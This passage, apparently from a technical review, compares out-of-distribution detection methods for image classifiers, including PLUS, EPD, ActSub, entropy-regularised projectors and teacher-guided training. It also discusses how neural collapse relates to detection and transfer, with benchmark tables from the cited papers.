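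The results also don't show that both halves of the joined vector matter much, since the original features alone did nearly as well as the full method on NINCO with both networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested versions that used only h or only H_m, without the logit, and measured the area under a curve that plots correctly labelled known inputs against wrongly accepted unseen ones. With the ResNet-50, the suppressed features alone scored 0.365, the original features alone 0.681 and the full method 0.699. With Hiera-H, the three scores were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812.

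These findings qualify the claim of Li and colleagues but do not refute it. A network trained on 1,000 varied classes has learned many features that are not used to identify a given class, and some of them will respond to an unseen input. Far fewer such features are available in a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

### What overlap rules out

Inputs with identical features also limit what any detector can achieve in theory. Suppose that half of all inputs are unseen, and that 20% of known inputs and 10% of unseen inputs have the same feature vector, so a detector must treat them alike. If it accepts them, it is wrong about the unseen ones, which are 5% of all inputs, and if it rejects them, it is wrong about the known ones, which are 10%. Even a detector with complete knowledge of both distributions therefore has an error rate of at least 5%.

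*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* examines which assumptions make detection learnable when known and unseen inputs do not overlap. Detection is learnable if, given enough known examples, a detector's error will very probably fall below any chosen level. A stronger definition also requires being able to state in advance how many examples are needed.

| Assumption about known and unseen inputs | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
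|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions has a density that changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and the known inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | Not always, in two or more dimensions | Not always |
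| The same, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | Not always |

A lack of overlap between known and unseen classes is not enough for reliable detection, because infinitely many pairs of known and unseen distributions fit any finite training set. A detector that guards against all of them has to reject too many known inputs. If a gap of known size separates the classes, the detector can accept every input closer to a training example than the width of the gap, since no unseen input can be that close. With enough training examples, it accepts nearly all known inputs.

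These results apply to whatever space the detector works in. Overlap in one layer therefore rules out error-free detection from that layer, but a detector that uses another layer, a differently trained network or the image itself may still separate the inputs.

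## Unseen classes that resemble known ones

Unseen inputs are harder to tell from known ones when their classes have more in common. According to Shin and Kim, this is because far-OOD inputs mostly fail to activate the feature directions characteristic of their predicted class, while near-OOD inputs activate those directions much as members of the class do. A detector that looks for weak activation would then catch most far-OOD inputs but miss many near-OOD ones.

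They publish no activation rates for the two groups, so their evidence for this claim is indirect. It comes mostly from the performance of PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal), a method they based on the claim.

### How PLUS works

PLUS measures how typical an input is of its predicted class and adds the result to the score of another detector. It has six steps:

1. Scale every feature vector to length 1, and train an SAE on the vectors of the training pictures. The SAE has a dictionary of 6,144 directions and describes each picture with at most 32 of them.
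2. For each known class, average the SAE activations over its training pictures and keep the 16 directions with the highest averages.
3. Find 16 perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, so that overlap between the original directions does not distort distances. These vectors are the columns of a matrix Q_c.
4. Project the class's training features onto this subspace, and compute their mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c.
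5. For a new input with feature vector x and predicted class c, compute the squared distance z = (Q_cᵀx − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (Q_cᵀx − μ_c).
6. Rescale z and the other detector's score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on correctly labelled known pictures. With both scores oriented so that higher means less familiar, add half of z to the other score.

The distance in step 5 is a squared Mahalanobis distance within the class's subspace. Suppose the cat subspace has only two directions. Cats average 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02 and no correlation. A cat at (0.7, 0.4) and an unseen dog at (0.6, 0.5) are both 0.1 from the mean, but z is 1 for the cat and 25 for the dog. The dog's activation is at least as strong as an average cat's in both directions, so a detector that rejects only weak activations would accept it as a cat.

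PLUS discards the part of the feature vector outside the class's subspace, which is the kind of information that ViM uses. That part still has an indirect effect through the scaling in step 1. The toy dog at (3, 0, 4) becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8), so its muzzle coordinate reduces its fur coordinate to 0.6, compared with 1 for a typical cat.

### What PLUS adds to other detectors

Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. They used the same settings throughout and estimated all statistics from known classes.

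The largest gains went to detectors that had been doing badly. ASH, which fails on transformers, rose from 46.5% to 70.8% on a Swin-T but stayed below the 76.8% that the maximum softmax probability reaches by itself. Strong detectors gained less. The relative Mahalanobis score, for example, rose from 80.0% to 81.5% on a ViT-B/16. In 378 comparisons, each covering one detector on one test set, far-OOD AUROC improved 321 times and never fell by more than about 1.8 points.

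Combining two detectors often helps regardless of what they measure, so Shin and Kim also tried six existing detectors in place of PLUS. On the ViT-B/16, PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the existing detectors. PLUS also improved each of 714 combinations that already contained two detectors.

They changed one part of PLUS at a time to find out where the gain comes from. The base detector in this test was MDS++, a Mahalanobis score on feature vectors scaled to length 1. The table shows near-OOD AUROC.

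| Added to MDS++ | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9% | 74.7% | 78.9% |
| PLUS | 81.2% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| PLUS with one covariance matrix for all classes | 80.6% | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| PLUS with every direction weighted equally | 80.3% | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| PLUS with 16 random directions per class | 79.6% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| PLUS with 16 random SAE directions per class | 79.3% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
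| PLUS with each class's 16 main principal components | 81.6% | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| A separate covariance matrix per class, using all directions | 80.5% | 75.6% | 79.1% |

Random directions gave essentially no gain, so the directions must matter for the class. Each class also needs its own covariance matrix, especially on the ResNet-50, where a shared matrix removed almost all of the gain. Using all directions helped less than using 16, probably because a class has too few training images to reliably estimate how its features vary in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

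The SAE matters less, since each class's own principal components did better than the SAE directions on five of the seven networks and the two averages were the same (79.7%). The SAE directions were more consistent, as they were never more than 0.9 points behind the best choice of subspace, while principal components were up to 1.9 points behind. The success of principal components fits Balachandran's finding that most of the difference between known and unseen inputs lies in directions where known features vary widely.

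PLUS helped least on Textures. On the transformers, z alone had an AUROC of only about 74% to 78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim explain that pictures of pure texture have no object or scene structure and so deviate little within the predicted class's subspace. This is hard to reconcile with their general claim, because a far-OOD picture that failed to activate its predicted class's directions should have unusual coordinates in that subspace, unless members of the class also vary widely there.

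### Class averages and single pictures

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) took more direct measurements in *Sparsity as a Key*. They trained an SAE on ViT-B/16 features, with a dictionary of 7,680 directions and up to 128 active per image. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they averaged the activations over its training images and took the top 5% of directions as its core features.

They then compared classes by Jaccard similarity, the number of core features two classes share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. This similarity was close to zero for nearly all pairs, and the few visible overlaps were between related classes, such as breeds of cat.

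Oh and colleagues conclude that the classes have disjoint core features, but this can be only approximately true, and only for pairs of classes. Each class has 384 core features, so the dictionary can hold at most 20 classes without overlap. With 1,000 classes, each direction is a core feature of 50 classes on average. Two random sets of 384 directions would share about 19, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.03.

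These sets meet the weaker condition of exclusivity, as the equal-sized sets in SNN do. So an ordinary network can have exclusive class averages without the special training of SHELS, at least after an SAE has transformed its features.

Closely related classes have much more similar average activations than unrelated classes do. The cosine is 0.94 between the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky, compared with 0.03 between the Shih-Tzu and the passenger car. Shin and Kim found the same pattern in the 16 directions that PLUS selects. On the ViT-B/16, the Jaccard similarity averaged 0.26 between a class and its nearest neighbour and 0.003 between unrelated classes. An unseen breed could be as close to the husky as the Eskimo dog is, so near-zero overlap between most known classes is weak evidence that near-OOD inputs will be well separated from them.

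Oh and colleagues also measured which features unseen inputs activate. Photographs from iNaturalist that the network labelled "plant pot" strongly activated the core features of plant pots but hardly any core features of rosehips. Averaged over all classes, OOD inputs activated the core features of their predicted class far more than those of other classes, but less than true members did. Their activations were also more evenly spread, without the few very strong ones that members have.

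These measurements qualify both halves of Shin and Kim's claim. Inputs from far-OOD sets activate their predicted class's features, though less strongly than members of that class do. The same is true of inputs from NINCO, a near-OOD set, as the familiarity view predicts. Near and far inputs therefore seem to differ only in degree. However, Oh and colleagues plot no example classes from SSB-hard, the near-OOD set on which detectors do worst.

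Their detector, Energy Profile Divergence (EPD), compares the pattern of activation with the class average. It uses the top 15% of the predicted class's directions and divides the activations by their sum, both for the input (giving shares P_i) and for the class average (giving Q_i). The score is

EPD = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

Suppose a class has three such directions, with average shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An unseen input with the flatter shares 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.17. An input that activates all three directions at half the usual strength has the same shares as the class and scores 0. EPD therefore detects a change in the shares but not a uniform weakening.

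On the ViT-B/16, EPD had a near-OOD AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary distance between activations, which, unlike EPD, depends on their strength. Oh and colleagues emphasise EPD's average FPR95 of 41.0%, the lowest in their main comparison, but their appendix results for MDS++ average 39.5%.

The separation between class averages seems to conflict with another of Shin and Kim's measurements. In their SAE for the ViT-B/16, the sets of active directions in two pictures of the same class had an average Jaccard similarity of only about 0.09, which means the pictures shared about five of their 32 active directions.

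Both results can be true because a class can use many more directions than any one of its pictures does. If each cat picture activated 32 directions at random from a pool of 190, two cat pictures would share about five. If truck pictures used a pool with none of the same directions, the class averages would not overlap. Oh and colleagues found that a class activates about 19% of the dictionary on average, while a single picture activates at most 1.7%.

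Most true members of a class fail to activate many of the class's SAE directions, so a detector cannot just check whether a picture activates them. PLUS instead projects the original feature vector of every picture in a class onto the same 16 directions, which gives each picture 16 coordinates whether or not the SAE would have made those directions active.

### Directions the classifier uses and ignores

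A feature vector can also be divided according to its effect on the label. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this by factorising the matrix W of class weights:

W = UΣVᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly a step along each one changes the logits. Zöngür and colleagues call the first k directions decisive and the rest insignificant. They choose k so that the two parts of the training features have about the same average length. In the toy network, the fur and wheel neurons are decisive and the muzzle neuron is insignificant. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 directions have no effect on any logit.

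ViM makes a similar division, but based on how much the features vary rather than how the classifier uses them. The two divisions can differ considerably. In a ResNet-50, for example, the direction in which features vary most overlaps strongly with the direction that adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax unchanged.

The method, ActSub, scores the two parts separately. For the insignificant part, it computes the average cosine similarity to the most similar training pictures. For the decisive part, it applies SCALE and then computes the energy score. The table shows AUROC for the ResNet-50 on OpenOOD.

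| Score | Part of the features | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with training pictures | Decisive | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Cosine with training pictures | All | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Cosine with training pictures | Insignificant | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| SCALE | All | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| SCALE | Decisive | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| ActSub | Both parts, scored separately | 84.2% | 97.0% |

Directions that the classifier uses were best for detecting near-OOD inputs, while directions that it ignores were best for far-OOD ones. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls even OOD features towards the directions the classifier uses, which makes them look familiar there. The ignored directions get little or no training signal, so they keep general information about the image, much as a random network would.

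The near-OOD gain has a different cause. Activity in insignificant directions has little or no effect on the label, but it changes which neurons are strongest and therefore changes SCALE's scaling factor. Removing only the directions with no effect on the logits raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 81.7%. Most of the gain came from also removing directions with a weak effect.

This result seems consistent with COSTARR, which benefits from features with near-zero weights for the predicted class. Those features matter for other classes, so many of them would probably count as decisive here.

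ActSub was less successful on the ViT-B/16. Its better version reached 78.5% on near-OOD and 91.6% on far-OOD inputs, and the relative Mahalanobis score did better on both. One reason may be that this network has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so every direction in its feature space may affect the logits.

### Results across degrees of shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and looked for the same kind of pattern. They used CLIP distances to sort OOD sets into near, middle and far groups, and tested for groups of top-performing scores that were statistically indistinguishable. Their known data had small images and at most 200 classes.

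On VGG-13, an older convolutional network, the energy score and the maximum logit won most often on near sets. At middle distances, the energy score shared the lead with CTM, which compares feature directions with those of the class signatures, and fDBD, which measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. On far sets, the leaders were CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, which combines energy with similarity to training pictures. As distance grew, the lead thus shifted from scores based on the classifier's output to scores that use the geometry of the features, roughly as one would expect from ActSub.

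Fine-tuned ViTs did not follow this progression. No single kind of score did best on near sets. At middle distances, a nonlinear version of subspace reconstruction did best for three of the four known datasets, and scores such as ViM did well on far sets. Grouping the OOD sets as only "near" or "far" hid some of these differences. For a ViT trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied on the combined far group, although one had done best at middle distances and two others on the far sets.

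Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the difference between networks to neural collapse, which had gone much further in VGG-13 than in the ViTs. They projected features onto principal components before computing the scores. On the convolutional networks, one subspace for all classes usually worked better, while the largest gains on the ViTs came from a subspace fitted to the predicted class. Shin and Kim found a similar split. When they built PLUS from principal components, a shared set did better than class-specific sets on a ResNet-18 (73.9% against 72.0%) and worse on the ViT-B/16 (80.1% against 81.6%).

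If collapse determines which score works, measuring it should help in choosing one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks to suggest a shortlist of scores from measures of collapse alone. On ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist came closer to the best available score than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. But on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, the shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size.

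### Current results on near- and far-OOD inputs

The next table compares AUROC on the OpenOOD ImageNet benchmark. The figures for SCALE and ActSub come from Zöngür and colleagues, those for EPD from Oh and colleagues, and the rest from Shin and Kim. For most of the baselines that all three comparisons include, the figures agree to within 0.3 points. GEN is a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

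| Detector | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far | Swin-T near | Swin-T far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 86.3% |
| ViM | 72.0% | 92.6% | 77.0% | 92.9% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 78.2% | 92.3% |
| MDS++ | 74.7% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 93.3% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| EPD | – | – | 79.0% | 92.8% | 76.8% | 92.2% |
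| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 59.0% | 75.2% | – | – |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.2% | 97.0% | 77.1% | 90.6% | – | – |
| MDS++ with PLUS | 78.2% | 95.5% | 81.1% | 92.3% | 80.9% | 93.0% |
| GEN with PLUS | 81.1% | 92.9% | 79.7% | 92.1% | 81.6% | 91.8% |

No detector is best on all three networks. ActSub does best on the ResNet-50, although Zöngür and colleagues tuned it on OpenOOD's validation images, which include OOD examples. The best PLUS combination on that network, ASH with PLUS, had a near-OOD AUROC of 81.3%, no better than SCALE alone. Shin and Kim did not test PLUS with SCALE or ActSub, so adding it to either one might improve the results. On the two transformers, combinations with PLUS have the highest near-OOD results.

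Newer networks do somewhat better. GEN with PLUS reached 85.0% on near-OOD inputs with a ConvNeXt-B, and EPD reached 83.2% with DINOv2 features.

Near-OOD detection is much less reliable than far-OOD detection. On the ResNet-50, ActSub has an FPR95 of 14% for far-OOD inputs and 53% for near-OOD ones. Much of the difficulty comes from SSB-hard. On the ViT-B/16, the relative Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 72.8% on SSB-hard but 87.2% on NINCO, close to its 89.4% on Textures, a far-OOD set.

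### Where separation between classes is enough

Far-OOD detection does not seem to require a detailed model of each class. MDS++ measures distances to class signatures with one covariance matrix for all classes, and its far-OOD AUROC is between 93% and 95% on all three networks. Adding PLUS raised the AUROC slightly on the ResNet-50 and lowered it by about one point on the ViT-B/16 and 0.7 points on the Swin-T. The networks had only ordinary classification training, so this level of detection does not depend on forcing classes to have orthogonal features.

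Many inputs from an unseen class that resembles a known one fall within the range of features that the known class normally covers. Separating the known classes from one another does not remove this overlap, which may be why SHELS gained so little on CIFAR-10. The detector must also account for which combinations of features are normal for the known class. The ablations of PLUS support this, since its gains depended on directions chosen for the predicted class and, on the ResNet-50, almost entirely on that class's covariance matrix.

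Modelling the class more closely added only 1.2 to 3.5 points to the near-OOD AUROC of MDS++ on the three main networks. It also cannot help when the network gives an unseen dog the same features as a cat.

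## What separation costs in accuracy and transfer

Separating the known classes more sharply usually reduces accuracy on them only slightly, if at all. Accuracy fell by several points with SHELS, largely because of its strict threshold, but with most other methods that separate classes it fell by less than a point or even rose. Separation may do more harm to transfer, which is how useful a network's features are for learning other classes later.

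A network trained to distinguish cats from trucks can shrink each class to a single point by discarding everything that varies within the class, such as muzzle length among cats. It then has no features left for learning dogs. This loss matters most for systems like SHELS, which detect new classes and then learn them.

### Collapse across the layers of one network

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both effects together. They trained a VGG17, a convolutional network, on the 100 classes of ImageNet-100 and took three measurements at each of several layers:

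- Collapse is NC1 = (1/C) trace(Σ_W Σ_B†). Σ_W is the covariance of features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the class means do not vary. Lower values mean tighter classes. For two classes centred at −2 and 2 on a line, Σ_B is 4, so a variance of 1 within each class gives an NC1 of 0.125.
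- Detection error is the FPR95 of the energy score.
- Transfer error is the error rate of a new classifier, trained on the layer's frozen features to label the classes of an OOD dataset.

Across four OOD datasets, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. Layers with tighter class clusters therefore tended to detect better and transfer worse. The layers of a ResNet-18 showed the same pattern.

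A correlation across layers cannot show that collapse improves detection. Later layers are more collapsed, but they have also processed the image further and often classify known classes more accurately, and either difference could improve detection. The data points are also not independent, because each layer's single NC1 value is repeated for every OOD dataset.

The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer got 0 and the worst got 1. FPR95 values of 60%, 75% and 90% become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do 98%, 98.5% and 99%.

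### Varied features for transfer, collapsed features for detection

Harun and colleagues conclude that one set of features cannot serve both purposes well, so they divide the network. An encoder supplies features for learning new classes. A projector, made of two extra layers between the encoder and the classifier, supplies features for detection. The training loss is

L = L_cls + α L_reg

L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖

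L_cls is the classification loss, z̄_n is the encoder's feature vector for picture n, scaled to length 1, N is the number of pictures in a training batch, and α is 0.05. Each picture adds a penalty that depends on the distance from its vector to its nearest neighbour. The penalty is 0 at a distance of 1 and 2.3 at a distance of 0.1, and it grows without limit as the distance approaches 0.

The method is called entropy regularisation because these distances estimate the entropy of the features, a measure of how widely they spread. If every class shrank to a point, the entropy would fall to minus infinity.

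The projector is meant to make the classes collapse. Its weights form a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF) and stay frozen during training, and its output is scaled to length 1. The ETF arranges the layer's neurons and has no direct link to the 100 classes, so we can only tell whether the classes collapse by measuring it.

The table compares an ordinary network with the two parts of the divided one, with results averaged over eight OOD datasets. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%.

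| Network | Features | NC1 | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
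| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

Within each divided network, the projector detects unseen classes better and the encoder transfers better, as intended. The error on known classes rose by less than one point in all three networks. Between networks, however, more collapse does not always go with better detection. The ordinary VGG17 is more collapsed than the encoder of the divided VGG17 but detects worse, and the ViT-Tiny projector is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary ViT-Tiny but detects better.

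The detection results are weak in absolute terms. On aircraft, the divided VGG17 still accepted 99% of the OOD images. Both ordinary convolutional networks performed close to chance or worse, so they are an easy baseline to beat. Harun and colleagues did not compare their method with others designed for detection.

Some of the OOD sets also contain known classes. ImageNet-R consists of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, including the Chihuahua and the red fox, which are among the 100 known classes. STL-10 includes dogs, and ImageNet-100 has about 20 dog breeds. A detector that accepts these pictures as known is not clearly making a mistake.

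Harun and colleagues also changed parts of the VGG17 version one at a time.

| Version | Projector NC1 | FPR95 | Encoder transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.39 | 65.1% | 41.9% |
| No entropy regularisation | 0.26 | 67.5% | 44.6% |
| Entropy regularisation twice as strong | 0.43 | 65.9% | 42.6% |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0% | 39.4% |
| Projector output not scaled to length 1 | 0.58 | 68.9% | – |
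| One-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4% | 45.4% |
| Wider projector | 0.32 | 69.7% | 43.3% |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.37 | 69.5% | 52.0% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.47 | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| Classifier weights also frozen as an ETF | 0.09 | 69.5% | 57.4% |

Freezing the projector and scaling its output each made the classes tighter and improved detection, which fits the theory. Other changes do not fit. For example, freezing the classifier as an ETF produced by far the strongest collapse but worsened detection by more than four points. The correlation between NC1 and FPR95, calculated from these ten versions, is only 0.07, or 0.19 without the one-layer projector. The versions differ in more than collapse, but this correlation still supports the theory much less than the correlation of 0.77 across layers.

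Detection and transfer clearly trade off across the layers of one network, but the ablations also show that changes in training can improve both. Replacing batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole training batch, lowered FPR95 by 4.4 points and transfer error by 10.1. Entropy regularisation lowered both by more than two points.

### When all the known classes come from one domain

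Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that compression can worsen detection itself. They study datasets whose classes all come from one domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. A network can sort tissue types without encoding that a picture shows tissue, because every training picture does. It may then fail to detect that a handwritten digit is out of distribution.

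They divide the input x into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which they assume to be independent. They model training as an information bottleneck, in which a representation z minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here y is the label, β is a weight, and the mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that a reveals about b. A sufficient representation keeps everything that x reveals about y. Yang and colleagues prove that a sufficient representation with the lowest loss contains no information about the domain features:

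1. The network computes z from x without randomness, so I(x; z) equals H(z), the total information in z.
2. All sufficient representations have the same I(z; y), so the loss ranks them by H(z) alone.
3. Within the training data, the label depends only on x_y. A representation can therefore be sufficient without recording x_d, and recording it would only increase H(z).
4. At the minimum, I(x_d; z) is therefore 0.

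For example, distinguishing two equally common tissue types takes one bit. If z also recorded whether the stain was light or dark, with both shades equally common and independent of tissue type, H(z) would rise to two bits without helping to predict the label.

The proof describes an ideal case that real training may not reach, because networks minimise a classification loss and may keep unnecessary information. It also covers only the training distribution, so a representation that ignores the stain in tissue images may still respond unusually to an image of a digit.

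For incomplete compression, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality. If half of all inputs are foreign (from another domain) and the features contain I bits about which ones, a detector's error rate e must satisfy

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

With half a bit of mutual information, the error rate is at least 11%, and with a tenth of a bit it is at least 32%. Accurate detection therefore proves that the features contain the information, but detection can be poor even when they do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and did not measure the mutual information directly.

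Their results suggest that much of the information often survives. With a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over the foreign datasets, while the Mahalanobis score on the same network had 12.5%. The paper's abstract gives the 53% as the result for MNIST digits, but the softmax result for MNIST alone was 38.2%. These FPR95 values follow the OpenOOD convention, which counts OOD inputs as the positives, so they are not comparable with those of Harun and colleagues.

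The proposed remedy is a filter that runs before the ordinary detector. It represents each image with a frozen DINOv2 network and measures its distance to the 50th-nearest training image. The threshold is set so that 99% of training images pass, and the ordinary detector then scores the images that pass.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on 11 single-domain datasets, holding out about a third of the classes in each as unseen classes. They left the rock dataset out of the averages. With a ResNet-50 and a nearest-neighbour detector, the filter reduced the average FPR95 on foreign pictures from 25.8% to 2.5%. The average on held-out classes barely changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. DINOv2 features alone gave an FPR95 of 0.9% on foreign pictures but 79.7% on held-out classes, so the classifier's own features were still necessary.

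The filter depends on a clean and narrow training set. Outliers among the rock photographs, such as a marble countertop, pushed the threshold so high that FPR95 on out-of-distribution pictures stayed at 52.5%. Accepting 98% of training pictures instead of 99% reduced FPR95 to 27.9%.

### Learning from a teacher with broader training

The filter requires a second network whenever the classifier is in use. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, instead use DINOv2 only during training, and they explain the problem through geometry. The covariance of the known features has two parts:

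Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

Variation between classes occupies at most C − 1 directions, where C is the number of classes. If training shrinks the variation within classes, nearly all remaining variation lies in those directions. The effective rank measures this. It is roughly the number of directions that share the variation, so it is 2 if two directions share all of it equally. A ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2 in a space of 2,048 dimensions. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of classes.

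Their bound for scores based on logits is

W₁(known scores, foreign scores) ≤ ‖W‖ε + L_S ητ

The left side is how far scores would have to shift, on average, for the two distributions to match. ‖W‖ is the size of the classifier's weights, and ε is the difference between known and foreign features inside the class subspace. τ is the size of the features outside that subspace, and η is the classifier's response to directions outside it. L_S is at most 1 for the energy score and 2 for the maximum softmax probability. If ε and either η or τ are small, these scores cannot separate known from foreign inputs.

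The subspace view depends on τ being larger for OOD inputs than for known ones. In the six strongly collapsed datasets, OOD features had more energy outside the class subspace in 28 of 30 runs. Collapse weakened this signal but did not remove it, which may be why ViM and the Mahalanobis score did much better than scores based on logits.

Teacher-guided training aims to strengthen the signal. The teacher, a frozen DINOv2 network, turns each training picture into a feature vector u. The method removes the directions that separate the teacher's class means:

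u_dom = (I − P_cls)(u − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix, P_cls projects onto those directions and μ is the teacher's overall mean. For tissue images, the remainder could describe stain or texture. A small extra head h has to predict u_dom from the student's features z, using the loss

L = L_CE + λ · average[1 − cos(h(z), u_dom)]

where L_CE is the classification loss and λ is 1. To predict the remainder, the student has to keep features that its labels do not require. After training, only the student remains.

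The table shows average FPR95 for a ResNet-50 over eight datasets, with ordinary training before the arrow and teacher-guided training after it.

| Score | Foreign pictures | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |
| Energy | 52.7% → 41.7% | 73.9% → 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% → 22.7% | 70.3% → 68.4% |
| ViM | 26.4% → 15.7% | 70.1% → 60.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |
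| Mahalanobis on the teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Accuracy on known classes rose on five datasets, by up to 7.7 points for rocks, barely changed on two, and fell by 4.1 points for yoga poses. Detection results also varied. On FashionMNIST, the energy score's FPR95 on foreign pictures worsened from 16% to 54%. When the student was also a DINOv2 network, teacher guidance lowered the Mahalanobis score's average by less than one point, probably because teacher and student started with the same features.

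Effective rank does not explain these results well. The rock classifier was the least collapsed, with an effective rank of 308, but its Mahalanobis FPR95 on foreign pictures was 46.5%, compared with 12.7% for the strongly collapsed colon classifier. For yoga poses, teacher guidance raised the effective rank from 4.5 to 47.0, but the Mahalanobis FPR95 rose slightly, from 30.2% to 31.7%. Keeping more directions helps only if foreign inputs differ from known ones along them. The rock classifier's features may also be poor because it had only about 1,250 training pictures.

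### Whether the findings conflict

Harun and colleagues link compact classes to better detection, while Yang and colleagues find the opposite. Differences in training data can explain much of this disagreement. ImageNet-100 includes dogs, crabs, furniture and vehicles, so the features that separate its classes can also describe many other images. Separating six types of colon tissue requires a much narrower set of features, and compressing the network to that set removes more of the information needed to detect an image from outside those classes.

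The transfer errors that Harun and colleagues report and the missed foreign pictures may have the same cause, because learning a new class and recognising a foreign picture can both require features that training on the known labels does not encourage.

Compact classes may also help detect new classes from a familiar domain but hurt detection of pictures from foreign domains. Yang and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls pictures of the same class together. With nearest-neighbour detection, this network did better than the ordinary one on held-out classes (64.7% against 70.3%, where lower is better) but worse on foreign pictures (44.4% against 35.0%). The evidence is weak, because detection with the Mahalanobis score got worse on both and the two networks had different training schedules.

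Teacher guidance does not fit that division, since it both reduced collapse and improved detection of held-out classes. But it also gave the student information from DINOv2, so the improvement may not come from the looser clustering of classes. An experiment to settle the question would have to vary only collapse and test both kinds of shift on the same networks.

Later papers also cite *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) for opposite conclusions. Harun and colleagues and Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse improves detection. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse harms detection and that L2 normalisation, which scales feature vectors to length 1, partly undoes this harm. The original supports the first reading. Haas and colleagues found that L2 normalisation made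 collapse begin earlier and linked the earlier collapse to better detection, although they did not present collapse as the only explanation.

In a follow-up that may explain the confusion, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that normalisation frees the lengths of feature vectors from the constraints of collapse and so preserves more information. Under ordinary training, full collapse fixes both the length and direction of a class's feature vectors. With normalisation, the classification loss depends only on direction, so lengths can still vary. A normalised network can thus be more collapsed in direction and less collapsed in length, and describing only one effect would be misleading.

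*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2026) reports a related problem, feature collapse, in networks trained with LogitNorm, which normalises the logits instead of the features. The paper adds a loss term based on distances between features, which improves many post-hoc detectors.

### More classes than feature dimensions

None of these experiments on collapse used a network with more known classes than feature dimensions. Harun and colleagues used 100 classes and at least 192 dimensions, and Yang and colleagues' largest task had 67 known classes and 2,048 dimensions. Networks with more classes than dimensions are common in practice, such as the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet.

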